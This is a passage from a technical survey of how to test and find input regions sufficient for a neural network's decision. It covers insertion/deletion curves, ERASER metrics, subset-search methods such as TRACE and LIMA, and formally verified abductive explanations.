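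The area is the average over the four steps, where each step's value is the mean of its starting and ending scores. For the first order this is (0.35 + 0.8 + 0.925 + 0.975) / 4 = 0.7625, and for the second it is (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.55 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.425. The first map is the better guide to what the model needs. Its curve also shows that A and B together give 0.9 with this baseline, so if 0.9 is accepted as high enough, these two regions are a sufficient set.

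The area alone doesn't identify this set, so it helps to look at the curve as well. A curve of 0, 0.6, 0.95, 1.0 and 1.0 also has an area of 0.7625, but it reaches 0.95 with two regions, while the first curve in the table needs three.

If the insertion and deletion tests use the same baseline, the deletion area of a ranking equals the insertion area of the reversed ranking. For example, removing regions in the order B, A, C, D leaves images that show A, C and D, then C and D, then only D. Restoring the regions in the order D, C, A, B produces the same images in reverse. The reverse of a random ranking is also random, so a random ranking has equal insertion and deletion areas on average. A map that beats chance should therefore have an insertion area well above its deletion area.

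### The same questions asked of text

Researchers who work on language models use a similar pair of measures from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. They call the words that an explanation singles out the *rationale*. Writing x for the whole text, r for the rationale and x∖r for the text without it, the measures are

- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)
- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖r)

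ERASER's sufficiency score measures how much the probability of the model's original prediction drops when everything except the rationale is removed, so a good rationale scores near zero. In contrast, a good set scores near 1 on Gu and colleagues' Suff(S). ERASER's comprehensiveness score, which corresponds to necessity, measures the drop when the rationale itself is removed, so a good rationale scores high.

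Suppose a classifier gives "The film was dull and badly acted" a 0.95 probability of being a negative review, and an explanation picks out "dull". If the model gives 0.90 to "dull" alone, sufficiency is 0.05, which is very good. If it gives 0.93 to the sentence without "dull", comprehensiveness is only 0.02, because the model can still rely on "badly acted". Both results can hold because "dull" is enough for the model to call the review negative, but so are other words that the explanation left out.

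Cai and colleagues draw a similar distinction for images. Removing the top-ranked features tests whether they include all the useful ones, so a map scores worse if it leaves out redundant features. Keeping the top-ranked features tests only whether those features matter to the model. This second test is closer to sufficiency, and a map can pass it while failing the first.

### How existing maps score

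*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compares 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. It uses three networks: ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a transformer that handles an image as a grid of patches; and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Each cell in the table below gives the insertion area, then the deletion area.

| Map | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
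|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.187 / 0.086 | 0.257 / 0.163 | 0.173 / 0.093 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 / 0.055 | 0.404 / 0.143 | 0.298 / 0.068 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 / 0.165 | 0.525 / 0.138 | 0.384 / 0.248 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 / 0.073 | 0.354 / 0.192 | 0.289 / 0.145 |

Integrated Gradients beats the plain gradient on both the insertion and deletion tests for all three networks. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best insertion area of all 11 methods and the worst deletion area. This is probably because its coarse map restores a whole patch of the object at once, which the network recognises quickly, while Integrated Gradients ranks scattered pixels highly, and removing those damages the picture everywhere. Grad-CAM is therefore a better starting point for finding what is enough for ResNet-50 to recognise an object, and Integrated Gradients is better for finding what the network can't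 do without.

Occlusion does poorly on insertion even though it makes its map by hiding parts of the image. Measuring the effect of one small patch at a time evidently doesn't produce a good order for restoring many patches together.

These averages hide a lot of variation between photographs. Grad-CAM's insertion area of 0.630 on ResNet-50, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.19. An auditor who cares about one decision should run the test on that image, which takes only about 50 runs of the model if the image is divided into 50 regions.

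The ranking of methods also changes with the data. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell images, Grad-CAM has the lowest insertion area of the 11 methods at 0.099, and the plain gradient reaches 0.180. On BreastMNIST, a set of breast scans, the plain gradient has a high insertion area of 0.855, but its deletion area is 0.915, so the target score stays high even as the parts the map marks as evidence are removed. Nine other methods also have insertion areas above 0.75 and deletion areas above 0.7, so a high insertion area on these scans is weak evidence for a map. Grad-CAM is the exception, with an insertion area of 0.474 and a deletion area of 0.411.

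*PhaseWin* (2026) tests maps this way on larger models. The paper mainly introduces a rival method that searches for good orderings of image regions, so its authors had an interest in showing that maps do badly. They divided each image into regions, usually 50 or 64, and converted pixel maps into region scores. For each model, the classification results use 5,000 images that it had labelled correctly. The caption results use 275 images.

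| Model and task | Map | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, classification | Plain gradient | 0.465 | 0.364 |
| | Path-integrated gradients | 0.506 | 0.335 |
| | RISE | 0.608 | 0.243 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, classification | Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| | Path-integrated gradients | 0.421 | 0.501 |
| | RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 |
| Grounding DINO, finding objects | Grad-CAM | 0.244 | 0.153 |
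| | RISE | 0.441 | 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, caption words | Plain gradient | 0.528 | 0.525 |
| | RISE | 0.554 | 0.502 |

Gradient maps do worst on CLIP, where both rows have a larger deletion area than insertion area. If the two tests share a baseline, restoring the regions from least to most important would bring the score back faster than following the map. Converting fine pixel scores into region scores may be partly to blame, but people do much the same by eye when they look at a heatmap. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that describes pictures in words, the plain gradient's two areas are almost equal, as they would be for a random order. Captions contain many words that the model could guess without the picture, so *PhaseWin* also reports results for visually sensitive words only. On those words the gradient does hardly better, with areas of 0.421 and 0.415.

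RISE does better than the gradient maps and Grad-CAM in every comparison in the table. Gu and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *PhaseWin*, found a similar gap on ResNet-101 with 64 regions, where the insertion area was 0.622 for RISE and 0.466 for the plain gradient. The original RISE paper also reported beating Grad-CAM on both tests with ImageNet photographs. Part of this advantage arises because RISE builds its maps from partly hidden images, which the tests also use. RISE also needs 5,000 runs per image in *PhaseWin*, while a plain gradient needs one backward pass.

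Areas under the curve from different papers are not comparable. The plain gradient scores 0.187 on ResNet-50 in the benchmark study and 0.465 on ResNet-101 in *PhaseWin*. The networks are closely related, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests, including whether they restore single pixels or whole regions.

A random ordering of the same image, tested in the same way, is a much better baseline. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of a network that identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves, includes one. Over 200 images, the insertion area was 0.932 for Grad-CAM, 0.925 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.902 for a random order. Restoring random parts of the leaf works nearly as well as following the maps, so the high insertion areas mostly reflect how easy the task is. The paper's conclusion that the highlighted region is sufficient to support the decision therefore goes too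 far. Its second measure of sufficiency, the average drop in confidence, was 41.5% for Grad-CAM. Confidence shouldn't fall that much if the region is enough for the decision.

Cai and colleagues also included random pixel orders, in a variant of the test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and fine-tunes the classifier's last layer before testing the classifier. Integrated Gradients clearly beat the random orders on ResNet-50 but was almost indistinguishable from them on Swin-T, a transformer.

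### What a ranking leaves untested

A replay runs the model only on the sets that the ranking produces. Four regions have 16 possible subsets, counting the empty set and the full image. The two replays in the worked example test eight of them, including only two of the six possible pairs, A with B and C with D. Regions B and C together might give 0.97, more than the 0.9 from A and B, and neither curve would show it. With 50 regions, a complete replay tests 51 subsets out of about 1.1 quadrillion.

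Gu and colleagues point out that even a good ranking of regions may not put the best set of a given size at the top. Two regions that each score well alone may repeat the same information, and a piece of background may matter only when part of the object is visible. The top two regions in a ranking always include the top one, but the best pair may not contain the best single region.

A poor replay score is also hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the model needs all four regions and returns 0 if any one is missing. Restoring the regions in any order gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.0, with an area of 0.125. No map could do better on that image, but an auditor who saw only the low area might blame the map.

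## The case for searching for a small set that is enough

Scoring each part of an input separately works well when each part adds a fixed amount to the target score, but the parts of a picture often act together. Suppose a photograph of a duck has three regions, where a is the pond and b and c are the two halves of the duck's head. Keeping different regions gives these target scores:

| Regions kept | Target score |
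|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| a | 0.5 |
| b | 0.3 |
| c | 0.3 |
| a and b | 0.6 |
| a and c | 0.6 |
| b and c | 0.95 |
| All three | 1.0 |

The pond is the best single region, but the best pair is the two halves of the head, so a ranking that puts the pond first cannot have the best pair as its top two. Researchers who favour subset search conclude that an explanation should be a set of parts. They run the model on candidate sets, so each score includes the effect of any interaction between the parts.

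### Hiding parts one by one

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for what they call sufficient input subsets. The user picks a threshold for the target score, and the algorithm looks for a small set of features that reaches the threshold while every other feature sits at its average value in the data. It has four steps:

1. Start with the complete input. Try hiding each feature in turn, and permanently hide the one whose absence leaves the highest score.
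2. Repeat until every feature is hidden, and record the order.
3. Starting from the fully hidden input, restore features in reverse order, beginning with the last one hidden, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored features are the first set.
4. Hide that set and repeat the procedure on the remaining features. Stop when they can't reach the threshold together.

In the duck example, the threshold is 0.9. Hiding the pond leaves a score of 0.95, while hiding either half of the head leaves 0.6, so the algorithm hides the pond first. It then hides the two halves of the head, b and c, and restores them in reverse order. The score reaches 0.95 once both are back. The pond alone gives a score of only 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the search ends with one set, b and c.

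The algorithm keeps hiding features after the score drops below the threshold, because the score can recover as more features disappear, and stopping early would miss the smaller set. Carter and colleagues also prefer hiding features to adding them, because when the algorithm tests a feature that matters only in combination with others, the others are still present.

Hiding any one feature in a finished set is guaranteed to bring the score below the threshold. But hiding two together might still leave the score above it, so the set may contain a smaller sufficient set. The algorithm returns nothing if the average input already reaches the threshold, since the model would make that decision by default.

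The number of sets shows how the features combine. For the min(x1, x2) model, where Integrated Gradients gave x1 all the credit, the algorithm returns one set containing both inputs at a threshold of 0.5. For the cat detector that needs only one eye, it returns two sets, each containing one eye.

Carter and colleagues tested the method on networks that read beer reviews and predict ratings for aspects such as aroma. They compared each set it found with the same number of top-ranked words from Integrated Gradients and other scoring methods. Many of the top-ranked sets fell well short of the threshold, which was 0.85 for aroma. When the researchers instead added words in ranked order until each set reached the threshold, the sets became much larger.

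This comparison favours the new method, which builds its sets to pass the same test. In a more independent experiment, researchers took 422 networks, each trained to predict whether a particular protein binds to a DNA sequence, and compared the sets with binding patterns that biologists already knew. The new method's sets matched those patterns more closely than the other methods' sets did. This second test assumes that an accurate network has learned the real patterns, which is likely but not certain.

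The sets can also reveal that a network relies on the wrong evidence. Human annotators had marked the sentences about aroma in some of the reviews, and those sentences alone were often not enough to preserve the network's decision. For a convolutional network trained on the same reviews, the sufficient sets for a good aroma rating included "delicious" and "very nice". Neither phrase is about smell, so this network probably fails to distinguish praise for the aroma from general praise.

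The main drawback is the amount of computation. Finding one set among 100 words takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 runs of the model, although a graphics processor can do many of them at once. Finding one among the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image would take about 1.26 billion runs, so searches on photographs usually work with a few dozen regions instead.

### Adding regions one by one

Greedy search builds the set in the other direction. It scores every region alone, keeps the best one, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining region most improves the set's score. Ruoyu Chen and colleagues introduced a search of this kind, LIMA, in 2024. Ordering all n regions takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Gu and colleagues report about 4,100 runs per image, which is consistent with two runs per comparison, one with the candidate set visible and one with it hidden.

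A greedy search that uses only sufficiency fails on the duck example. It picks the pond first because 0.5 is higher than 0.3, so it never tries b and c together, and the best score it can then reach with two regions is 0.6.

LIMA avoids this particular mistake because it adds sufficiency and necessity:

F(S) = f(x_S) + 1 − f(x_{U∖S})

The pond has a sufficiency of 0.5, but hiding it leaves a score of 0.95, so its necessity is only 0.05 and its total is 0.55. Each half of the head has a sufficiency of 0.3 and a necessity of 0.4, for a total of 0.7, so the search starts with one of the halves. Adding the other half brings the total to 1.45, compared with 1.3 for adding the pond, so the search correctly picks the two halves of the head.

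Redundant evidence can make greedy search pick the pond first again. Suppose a second duck's head, with halves d and e, works just as well as the first, and the score stays at 0.95 or higher whenever either head is complete. Hiding half of one head leaves the other complete, so that half's necessity is at most 0.05 and its total at most 0.35. The pond's total is at least 0.5.

People have often justified greedy search by analogy with problems that have diminishing returns (submodular scores), where adding an item to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one. In the classical versions of these problems, greedy search is guaranteed to reach a fixed fraction of the best possible score. *PhaseWin* shows that this guarantee doesn't carry over to the combined score F except in trivial cases.

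F(S) and F(U∖S) always add up to 2, because the two model scores cancel. A region therefore adds as much to F when it joins the empty set as when it joins all the other regions. The pond, for example, adds 0.55 both times. If a region's contribution could only shrink as the set grew, it would have to stay constant between these two points. Every region would then contribute a fixed amount whichever other regions were in the set, and there would be no need to search for sets.

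*PhaseWin* also offers a faster search. In each phase it scores all the remaining regions once, accepts the best, and discards those whose gain is only a small fraction of the best one's. It then compares the survivors in small groups instead of rescoring everything after each choice. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than to its square. The paper proves that the result is nearly as good as greedy search's, but only under certain conditions, including that adding evidence never lowers the score.

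The paper describes the loss in quality as small, but in Gu and colleagues' tests it depended on the network. Insertion area fell from 0.841 to 0.804 on ResNet-101 and from 0.668 to 0.569 on the ResNet-101 version of CLIP. The number of runs fell by more than half on both.

Greedy search also works for models that write text. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLE, which uses the probability of chosen answer tokens as the target score. A user can search for the image regions that support one word of a caption, such as "cat". The prompt and the earlier words of the caption stay fixed, so the search measures only the picture's contribution. On captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE took about 436 seconds per image, while LLaVA-CAM, a CAM-style map for such models, took 22. However, EAGLE needs only the model's output probabilities and used less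 than half as much memory.

### Sampling whole sets

TRACE, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, doesn't build a set region by region. The user decides how many regions the set should have, and the method draws complete sets of that size and gradually learns which regions to draw. The usual settings for classification are 8 regions out of 64, with 5 rounds of 32 sets:

1. Give every region the same weight.
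2. Draw 32 random sets of 8 regions, where regions with more weight are more likely to be included.
3. Run the model on each set and keep the 7 sets with the highest target scores.
4. Raise the weight of regions that appear often in those 7 sets, and lower the weight of the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there have been five rounds, then return the best set seen in any round.

The weights change quickly. After one round, a region that appeared in six of the seven best sets is about ten times as likely to be drawn first as a region that appeared in only one. A little smoothing keeps the chance of drawing a neglected region above zero.

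Because TRACE scores whole sets, it can find the duck's head without first finding that half a head is useful. But there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 regions from 64, so 160 draws can succeed only if good sets are fairly common. Gu and colleagues calculate that if 1 set in 200 reaches at least 80% of the best possible score, 160 purely random draws have a 55% chance of including one. If each round also multiplies the odds of drawing a good set by 1.5, the chance rises to 88%. The 1-in-200 share and the factor of 1.5 are both assumptions, so these figures show that the method could work but not how often it does.

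TRACE returns the best set it has tested, which may not be the best possible. The set may not be minimal either, because the user fixed its size in advance. An auditor who wants a minimal set can remove regions afterwards while the score stays high enough. With 8 regions, this takes at most 36 more runs.

When a test needs a complete ordering, the regions in TRACE's set come first and greedy search orders the rest. The table below gives the areas under the insertion and deletion curves for images that each network had labelled correctly. The Integrated Gradients row is for a method that Gu and colleagues call IG2 and attribute to the Integrated Gradients paper.

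| Method | CLIP ResNet-101, insertion / deletion | ResNet-101, insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.339 / 0.210 | 0.466 / 0.375 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.343 / 0.219 | not reported |
| RISE | 0.450 / 0.111 | 0.622 / 0.248 |
| Greedy search | 0.668 / 0.046 | 0.841 / 0.130 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 / 0.072 | 0.848 / 0.142 |

Greedy search performs much better than the maps, and running TRACE first improves insertion slightly. Results are similar for Qwen2.5-VL-3B answering yes/no questions about pictures, where the insertion area was 0.765 for LLaVA-CAM, 0.931 for greedy search and 0.935 for TRACE followed by greedy search.

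How well greedy search does depends on the set it starts from. On 100 images with another version of CLIP, greedy search alone had an insertion area of 0.839. Starting it from TRACE's set raised this to 0.872, while starting it from a random set lowered it slightly, to between 0.825 and 0.827.

TRACE isn't always the best way to start. Gu and colleagues also tried CoPAIR, a simpler method that merges neighbouring regions into larger groups and tests the groups singly and in pairs. On the CLIP ResNet-101 network, starting with CoPAIR led to an insertion area of 0.704, higher than starting with TRACE.

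### The search and the test measure nearly the same thing

Search does so well on insertion and deletion tests because it optimises almost the same quantity that the tests measure, which Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients do not. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal ordering of regions as the one with the highest total of F, summed over the first region, the first two regions, and so on. When F combines sufficiency and necessity, the sufficiency terms add up to the insertion curve and the necessity terms to the deletion curve turned upside down. Apart from the treatment of the end points, the best ordering is therefore the one with the largest gap between its insertion and deletion areas.

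Chen, Guo and colleagues ran EAGLE with only one half of its objective at a time and measured the results on captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| EAGLE's objective | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

Searching for sufficiency or necessity improves the corresponding test. The same happens with TRACE, which by default searches only for sufficiency. It raised the insertion area on both networks in the earlier table but made the deletion area worse.

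This weakens the claim that search is a more faithful method in general, because the competing maps weren't optimized for the test. It doesn't affect the claim that a particular set is enough, because that can be measured directly. If the model gives "duck" a probability of 0.95 when given only the duck's head, the result is the same whether the head was found by a search, a map or a guess.

Because a search tries thousands of masked images and keeps the highest score, some of the sets it finds may work only when the masked pixels are replaced with one particular baseline. Running the model on the chosen set with a replacement the search never used can catch this and takes little compute. Proving that the set is sufficient under every permitted replacement is a much stricter test. Sufficient sets can also look meaningless to people.

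Some of the evidence for this kind of search comes from tests that the search doesn't optimise, such as the DNA experiment. Chen, Sun and colleagues ran another such test. They used greedy search during training to penalise image classifiers for relying on regions outside the object, then examined the trained classifiers with RISE and gradient-based maps. In most combinations of classifier and map, the maps also placed more of the evidence on the object than before. The search had evidently detected something that other methods could detect too, although agreement among methods doesn't prove that the object's pixels are enough.

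### Repairing wrong answers

Gu and colleagues tested TRACE on questions that vision-language models had answered incorrectly. The questions came from RePOPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, with corrected labels. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had answered 270 of them incorrectly, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B had answered 300 incorrectly. For each question, TRACE looked for ten regions of the picture that gave the correct answer a high probability. The researchers then showed the model only those regions and checked whether it answered correctly.

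The researchers compared TRACE with LLaVA-CAM and with IGOS++, which uses gradients to adjust a mask. LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ rank regions, so the researchers restored regions in that order and counted a success if the model answered correctly at any point.

| Method | What counts as a success | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | Any point in the ordering | 69.63% | 68.33% |
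| IGOS++ | Any point in the ordering | 72.59% | 70.33% |
| CoPAIR | One chosen set | 84.44% | 82.67% |
| TRACE | One chosen set | 94.44% | 96.00% |
| Greedy search | Any point in the ordering | 99.26% | 99.33% |

TRACE does much better than the two baselines even though it gets only one attempt at the final test. Greedy search repairs almost everything when its whole ordering counts, but it needs about 4,100 runs to TRACE's 165 or so. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TRACE took 16 seconds per question, which is between LLaVA-CAM's 11 and IGOS++'s 22. For someone who wants one small set and doesn't need a ranking, this removes most of the usual objection that searching takes too much computation.

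The test scores the answer the model gives, so it's less circular than comparing areas under a curve, but it's still partly circular. TRACE searches for regions that raise the probability of the correct answer's first token, and in a yes/no question that token is practically the whole answer. TRACE also tries up to 160 sets before it submits one, and choosing among them requires the correct answer. LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ also start from the correct answer. IGOS++ runs the model on masked images while it adjusts its mask, so LLaVA-CAM is the only one of the three that doesn't try out masks before the test.

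The lack of random sets in the repair results is a more serious gap. Suppose the model wrongly detects a snowboard. The correct answer is "no", and a picture with 54 of its 64 regions hidden might produce "no" whichever ten regions remain. Under Carter and colleagues' rule about default decisions, the ten regions aren't evidence for "no" in any useful sense if the model also outputs "no" for an empty picture. Repairing a wrong "no" is more informative, because the visible regions must lead the model to detect an object it had missed. Separate results for the two kinds of error, compared with results for random sets of ten regions, would show how much of the 94% and 96% comes from the search.

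The repair test also shows little about why the model made the mistake, because a set that is enough for the correct answer isn't the evidence behind the wrong one. Chen and colleagues come closer to the cause in the EAGLE experiments, where they removed as few regions as possible until the answer changed. In one picture, InternVL3.5 failed to recognise a spoon partly behind a fork, but found it after they removed the head of the fork. When limited to removing 10% of the regions, EAGLE corrected more than twice as many answers as the best competing method on each of three models. These removals leave nearly all of the picture in place, so a general drift towards "no" is a less likely explanation for the corrections.

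### Sets of internal units and soft masks

Some researchers look for sufficient sets inside the network. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) searches for a set of units that preserves the predicted class, but would no longer do so if any single unit were removed. The units are feature maps in a convolutional network's last convolutional layer, or tokens that represent image patches near the end of a transformer. The method removes a unit by setting it to zero.

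They borrow the search from delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to cut a crashing input down to the part that causes the crash. The method tries to discard large groups first and moves to smaller groups when that fails. Suppose there are eight units and only units 2 and 4 are needed:

1. Switching off units 5 to 8 preserves the prediction, so the method discards them.
2. Switching off either half of the remaining four changes the prediction, so it tries single units.
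3. It can discard unit 1, and later unit 3.
4. Switching off unit 2 or unit 4 changes the prediction, so it returns {2, 4}.

For networks that simply add up the contributions of their feature maps, Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once and state that the guarantee still holds. It can fail if some units count against the predicted class. Suppose three units add +1, +3 and −3.5 to the class's lead over its only rival, which leaves a lead of 0.5. Testing them in order keeps the first two, since removing either would lose the lead, and discards the third. But the lead is now 4, so the first unit has become unnecessary, and a second pass would discard it.

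Khadka and colleagues compared the resulting maps with seven CAM-type methods, using eight networks and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. DD-CAM did best in 15 of 18 comparisons of faithfulness. On 1,000 chest X-rays, its maps also overlapped more with the areas radiologists had marked.

The method shows that a set of activations is enough, but this doesn't establish that a set of pixels is enough. By the last convolutional layer, each value in a feature map depends on a large area of the photograph. A map might be active over a polar bear partly because of the snow around it. Keeping that map preserves the snow's effect, which may be lost if only the bear's pixels are kept. The difference between keeping activations and keeping pixels is greater in transformers, where the patch tokens have already exchanged information. DD-CAM also always keeps the CLS token, which collects information from the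 whole image for the final classification. Testing whether a set of pixels is enough would require hiding the rest of the photograph and running the whole network again.

SEAMS, the method proposed by Trędowicz and colleagues, searches among pixels. It adjusts a mask by gradient descent, as Fong and Vedaldi's method does. The aim is to keep the mask small and the model's output close to its original value. That output can be a class probability or one of the network's internal representations of the image. Preserving different outputs leads to different masks for the same photograph, so a mask is enough only for the output it was built to preserve.

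SEAMS fills the unselected area with a mixture of heavily distorted and heavily blurred copies of the photograph. This avoids large blank areas, which can cause strange behaviour, but the blurred copy still shows the general layout and colours. If a classifier recognises polar bears by a broad expanse of white, blurring may preserve that evidence, and SEAMS could leave the snow out of its mask. Trędowicz and colleagues are careful to claim that the selected pixels are sufficient within this composite image. The mask doesn't show what the network could do with those pixels alone.

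### Several sets for one image

One input can have more than one minimal sufficient set. Carter and colleagues show a beer review with three non-overlapping sets of words, each enough on its own for the network to predict a good aroma. Hiding one set leaves the others in place, so the prediction could easily stay the same, as with "dull" and "badly acted" in the film review.

Counting only minimal sufficient sets that don't overlap can greatly understate how many exist. If a model needs any two of three regions, there are three such sets, but Carter and colleagues' algorithm returns only one, because after it hides the first pair, only one region is left. If a model needs any five of ten regions, there are 252 minimal sufficient sets, but at most two can be chosen without overlap. DD-CAM always returns one set, even when others exist, and which one it finds can depend on how it divides the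 units into groups.

TRACE's sets also depend on how many regions it is set to select, a choice that has little to do with the model. Gu and colleagues ran it with four regions and with eight on the same 100 images. On average, only 43% of the regions in the four-region set were among the top four of the eight-region set. As starting points for greedy search, though, the two sizes led to nearly equal insertion areas of 0.868 and 0.872. This suggests that quite different small sets can work almost equally well for the model, although some of the disagreement may come from random sampling, and the experiment didn't test whether each set was enough by itself.

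A single model can have several sufficient sets, and different models also rely on different sets. Carter and colleagues trained two networks of similar accuracy on the beer reviews and two on handwritten digits. In each pair, the sets that were enough for one network were usually not enough for the other. One of the digit networks recognised a 4 from a few connected strokes, while the other used pixels spread over the whole figure. Trędowicz and colleagues likewise report that different image networks often need different regions to preserve their outputs equally well. A sufficient set therefore depends on the particular network as well as the input.

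A search can find several sufficient sets, so "a sufficient set" is a safer term than "the evidence". The parts these sets share deserve special attention. If a region belongs to every sufficient set, hiding it must change the decision, because what remains can't be sufficient. If the sets share nothing, the model may not need any single region.

Even if the bear alone is enough for a model to predict "polar bear", the snow alone may be enough too, so an auditor has to hide the bear and search again.

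## The case for proving that a set is enough

A model may still label a dog's face "dog" against a black background and a blurred one, but change the label against a third. Researchers in formal explainability therefore require proof of robust sufficiency, meaning that the label stays the same under every permitted replacement of the background.

Even many tests can't replace such a proof. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied networks that pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results. On two credit datasets, they looked for sufficient sets by testing 1,000 evenly spaced values of each feature, then tried to prove the sets sufficient. The proof succeeded for only 31% of the sets on one dataset and 25% on the other. Samples can miss a narrow dip in a feature's contribution, and a search for small sets leaves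 little margin for such errors.

The definition comes from logic. A prime implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that guarantees the formula is true but no longer does so if any condition is removed. In 2018, Shih, Choi and Darwiche applied this idea to classifiers based on Bayesian networks, calling the result a PI-explanation. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), Ignatiev and colleagues independently extended it to more general classifiers. They use the term "abductive explanation" in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018). Abduction means reasoning from an outcome to something that would account for it. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) gives "sufficient reason" as another name. All three terms refer to a robustly sufficient set that would stop being so if anything were removed.

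### Minimal sets and smallest sets

Suppose a classifier has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes f = (x1 and x2) or x3. When all three inputs are 1, the output is 1. We can find a minimal set by starting with all three inputs fixed and trying to free them one at a time, letting each take either value. If the output can't change, the input stays free. Otherwise it returns to its original value and stays in the set.

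| Order of attempts | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Set left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | x1 can vary, because x3 = 1 | x2 can vary too, because x3 = 1 | x3 must stay, because three zeros give 0 | {x3} |
| 3, 1, 2 | x3 can vary, because x1 = x2 = 1 | x1 must stay, because x1 = x3 = 0 gives 0 | x2 must stay, because x2 = x3 = 0 gives 0 | {x1, x2} |

Both sets are subset-minimal, meaning that neither would be enough if any member were removed. Only {x3} is also cardinally minimal, meaning that no smaller set would be enough.

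Inputs that each pass the test separately cannot always be freed together. At (1, 1, 1), x1 can vary alone and so can x3, but the output changes if both become 0. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that the usual method therefore has to go through features in some order, and that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the user wanted to find out.

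Each check in this example takes only one run. Raising an input from 0 to 1 never lowers f, so setting every free input to 0 is the worst case. Neural networks seldom have such an obvious worst case.

### How a verifier decides whether a feature can vary

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network's output for every input in a given range. To test whether a feature can be removed from the set, the verifier holds the rest of the set at its original values and lets every other feature vary. It then tries to prove that the original class always keeps the highest score.

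*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A network with three inputs predicts class 2 when they are (0, 1, 1). Does the prediction stay the same if the first input varies between 0 and 1 while the others stay at 1?

1. One hidden unit computes 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3, so its value lies between 3 and 5. The other two hidden units lie between 3 and 5 and between 6 and 7.
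2. The score for class 1 is twice the first unit plus the other two, which puts it between 15 and 22.
3. The same arithmetic puts the score for class 2 between 46 and 55.
4. The lowest possible score for class 2 is above the highest possible score for class 1, so the label can't change.

Intervals like these always contain the true values, but they are often too wide, and overlapping intervals don't show whether the label can change. The verifier then splits the problem by picking a ReLU and computing tighter bounds separately for positive and negative input. Every split can double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially. The verifier also looks for a counterexample, often by following gradients towards a permitted input with a different label.

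A query can therefore end in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. Algorithms usually keep the feature after a timeout, so the final set is still provably sufficient but may not be minimal.

### What the permitted range does to the answer

A proof for a wide range also covers every narrower range inside it, so widening the range never makes the smallest sufficient set smaller. At one extreme, the free pixels may take any value, and the label "dog" must stay the same even if those pixels show a large, clear cat next to the dog's face. Few partial images would pass that test, so most work on image networks lets each free pixel change by at most a fixed amount, ε, from its original value.

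These distances can be tiny. Boumazouza and colleagues use 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so the "free" pixels still show almost the original picture. A proof that the letters on a stop sign are sufficient in this sense is closer to a statement about local sensitivity, although it covers every combination of small changes, while the gradient covers only infinitesimal ones. It doesn't show that the network would recognise the letters with the rest of the sign hidden.

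When the range of permitted changes is narrow enough, the smallest sufficient set is often empty, because none of those changes alters the label. Boumazouza and colleagues left such images out of their averages. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) reports an average set size of 1.6% of the features for one model of breast cancer data. The data has 30 features, so the average set contained about half a feature, and many of the sets must have been empty.

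Defenders of small ranges can reply that some users need this information. An engineer may want to know which pixels a slight disturbance must touch before a camera misreads a traffic sign. If a set is provably sufficient, disturbances of the permitted size that miss it can't change the label. Wide ranges are easier to justify for tabular data, where a feature such as age has natural limits. Refaeli and colleagues include tests in which the free features can take any admissible value.

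A set can be proven sufficient for a small range and still fail a replay on a black background, because black pixels may lie far outside that range. A set can also pass a replay without being provably sufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* checked sets from Carter and colleagues' search and from Anchors, which tests random replacements. Neither method uses proofs. On digits, small photographs and traffic signs, 22%, 0% and 6% of the sets from Carter and colleagues' method were provably sufficient, compared with 25%, 3% and 17% of those from Anchors. Most of these sets lack the stricter guarantee, but Carter and colleagues claim only that a set keeps the score high when the remaining features have average values, and the comparison doesn't test that claim.

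### Why the smallest set is so hard to find

Finding a minimal set takes one query per feature, or 784 queries for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels. Finding the smallest set may require comparing an exponential number of subsets. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues work out how hard this is for ReLU networks under each definition of sufficiency:

- **One fixed baseline:** the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set takes a single run, but no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.
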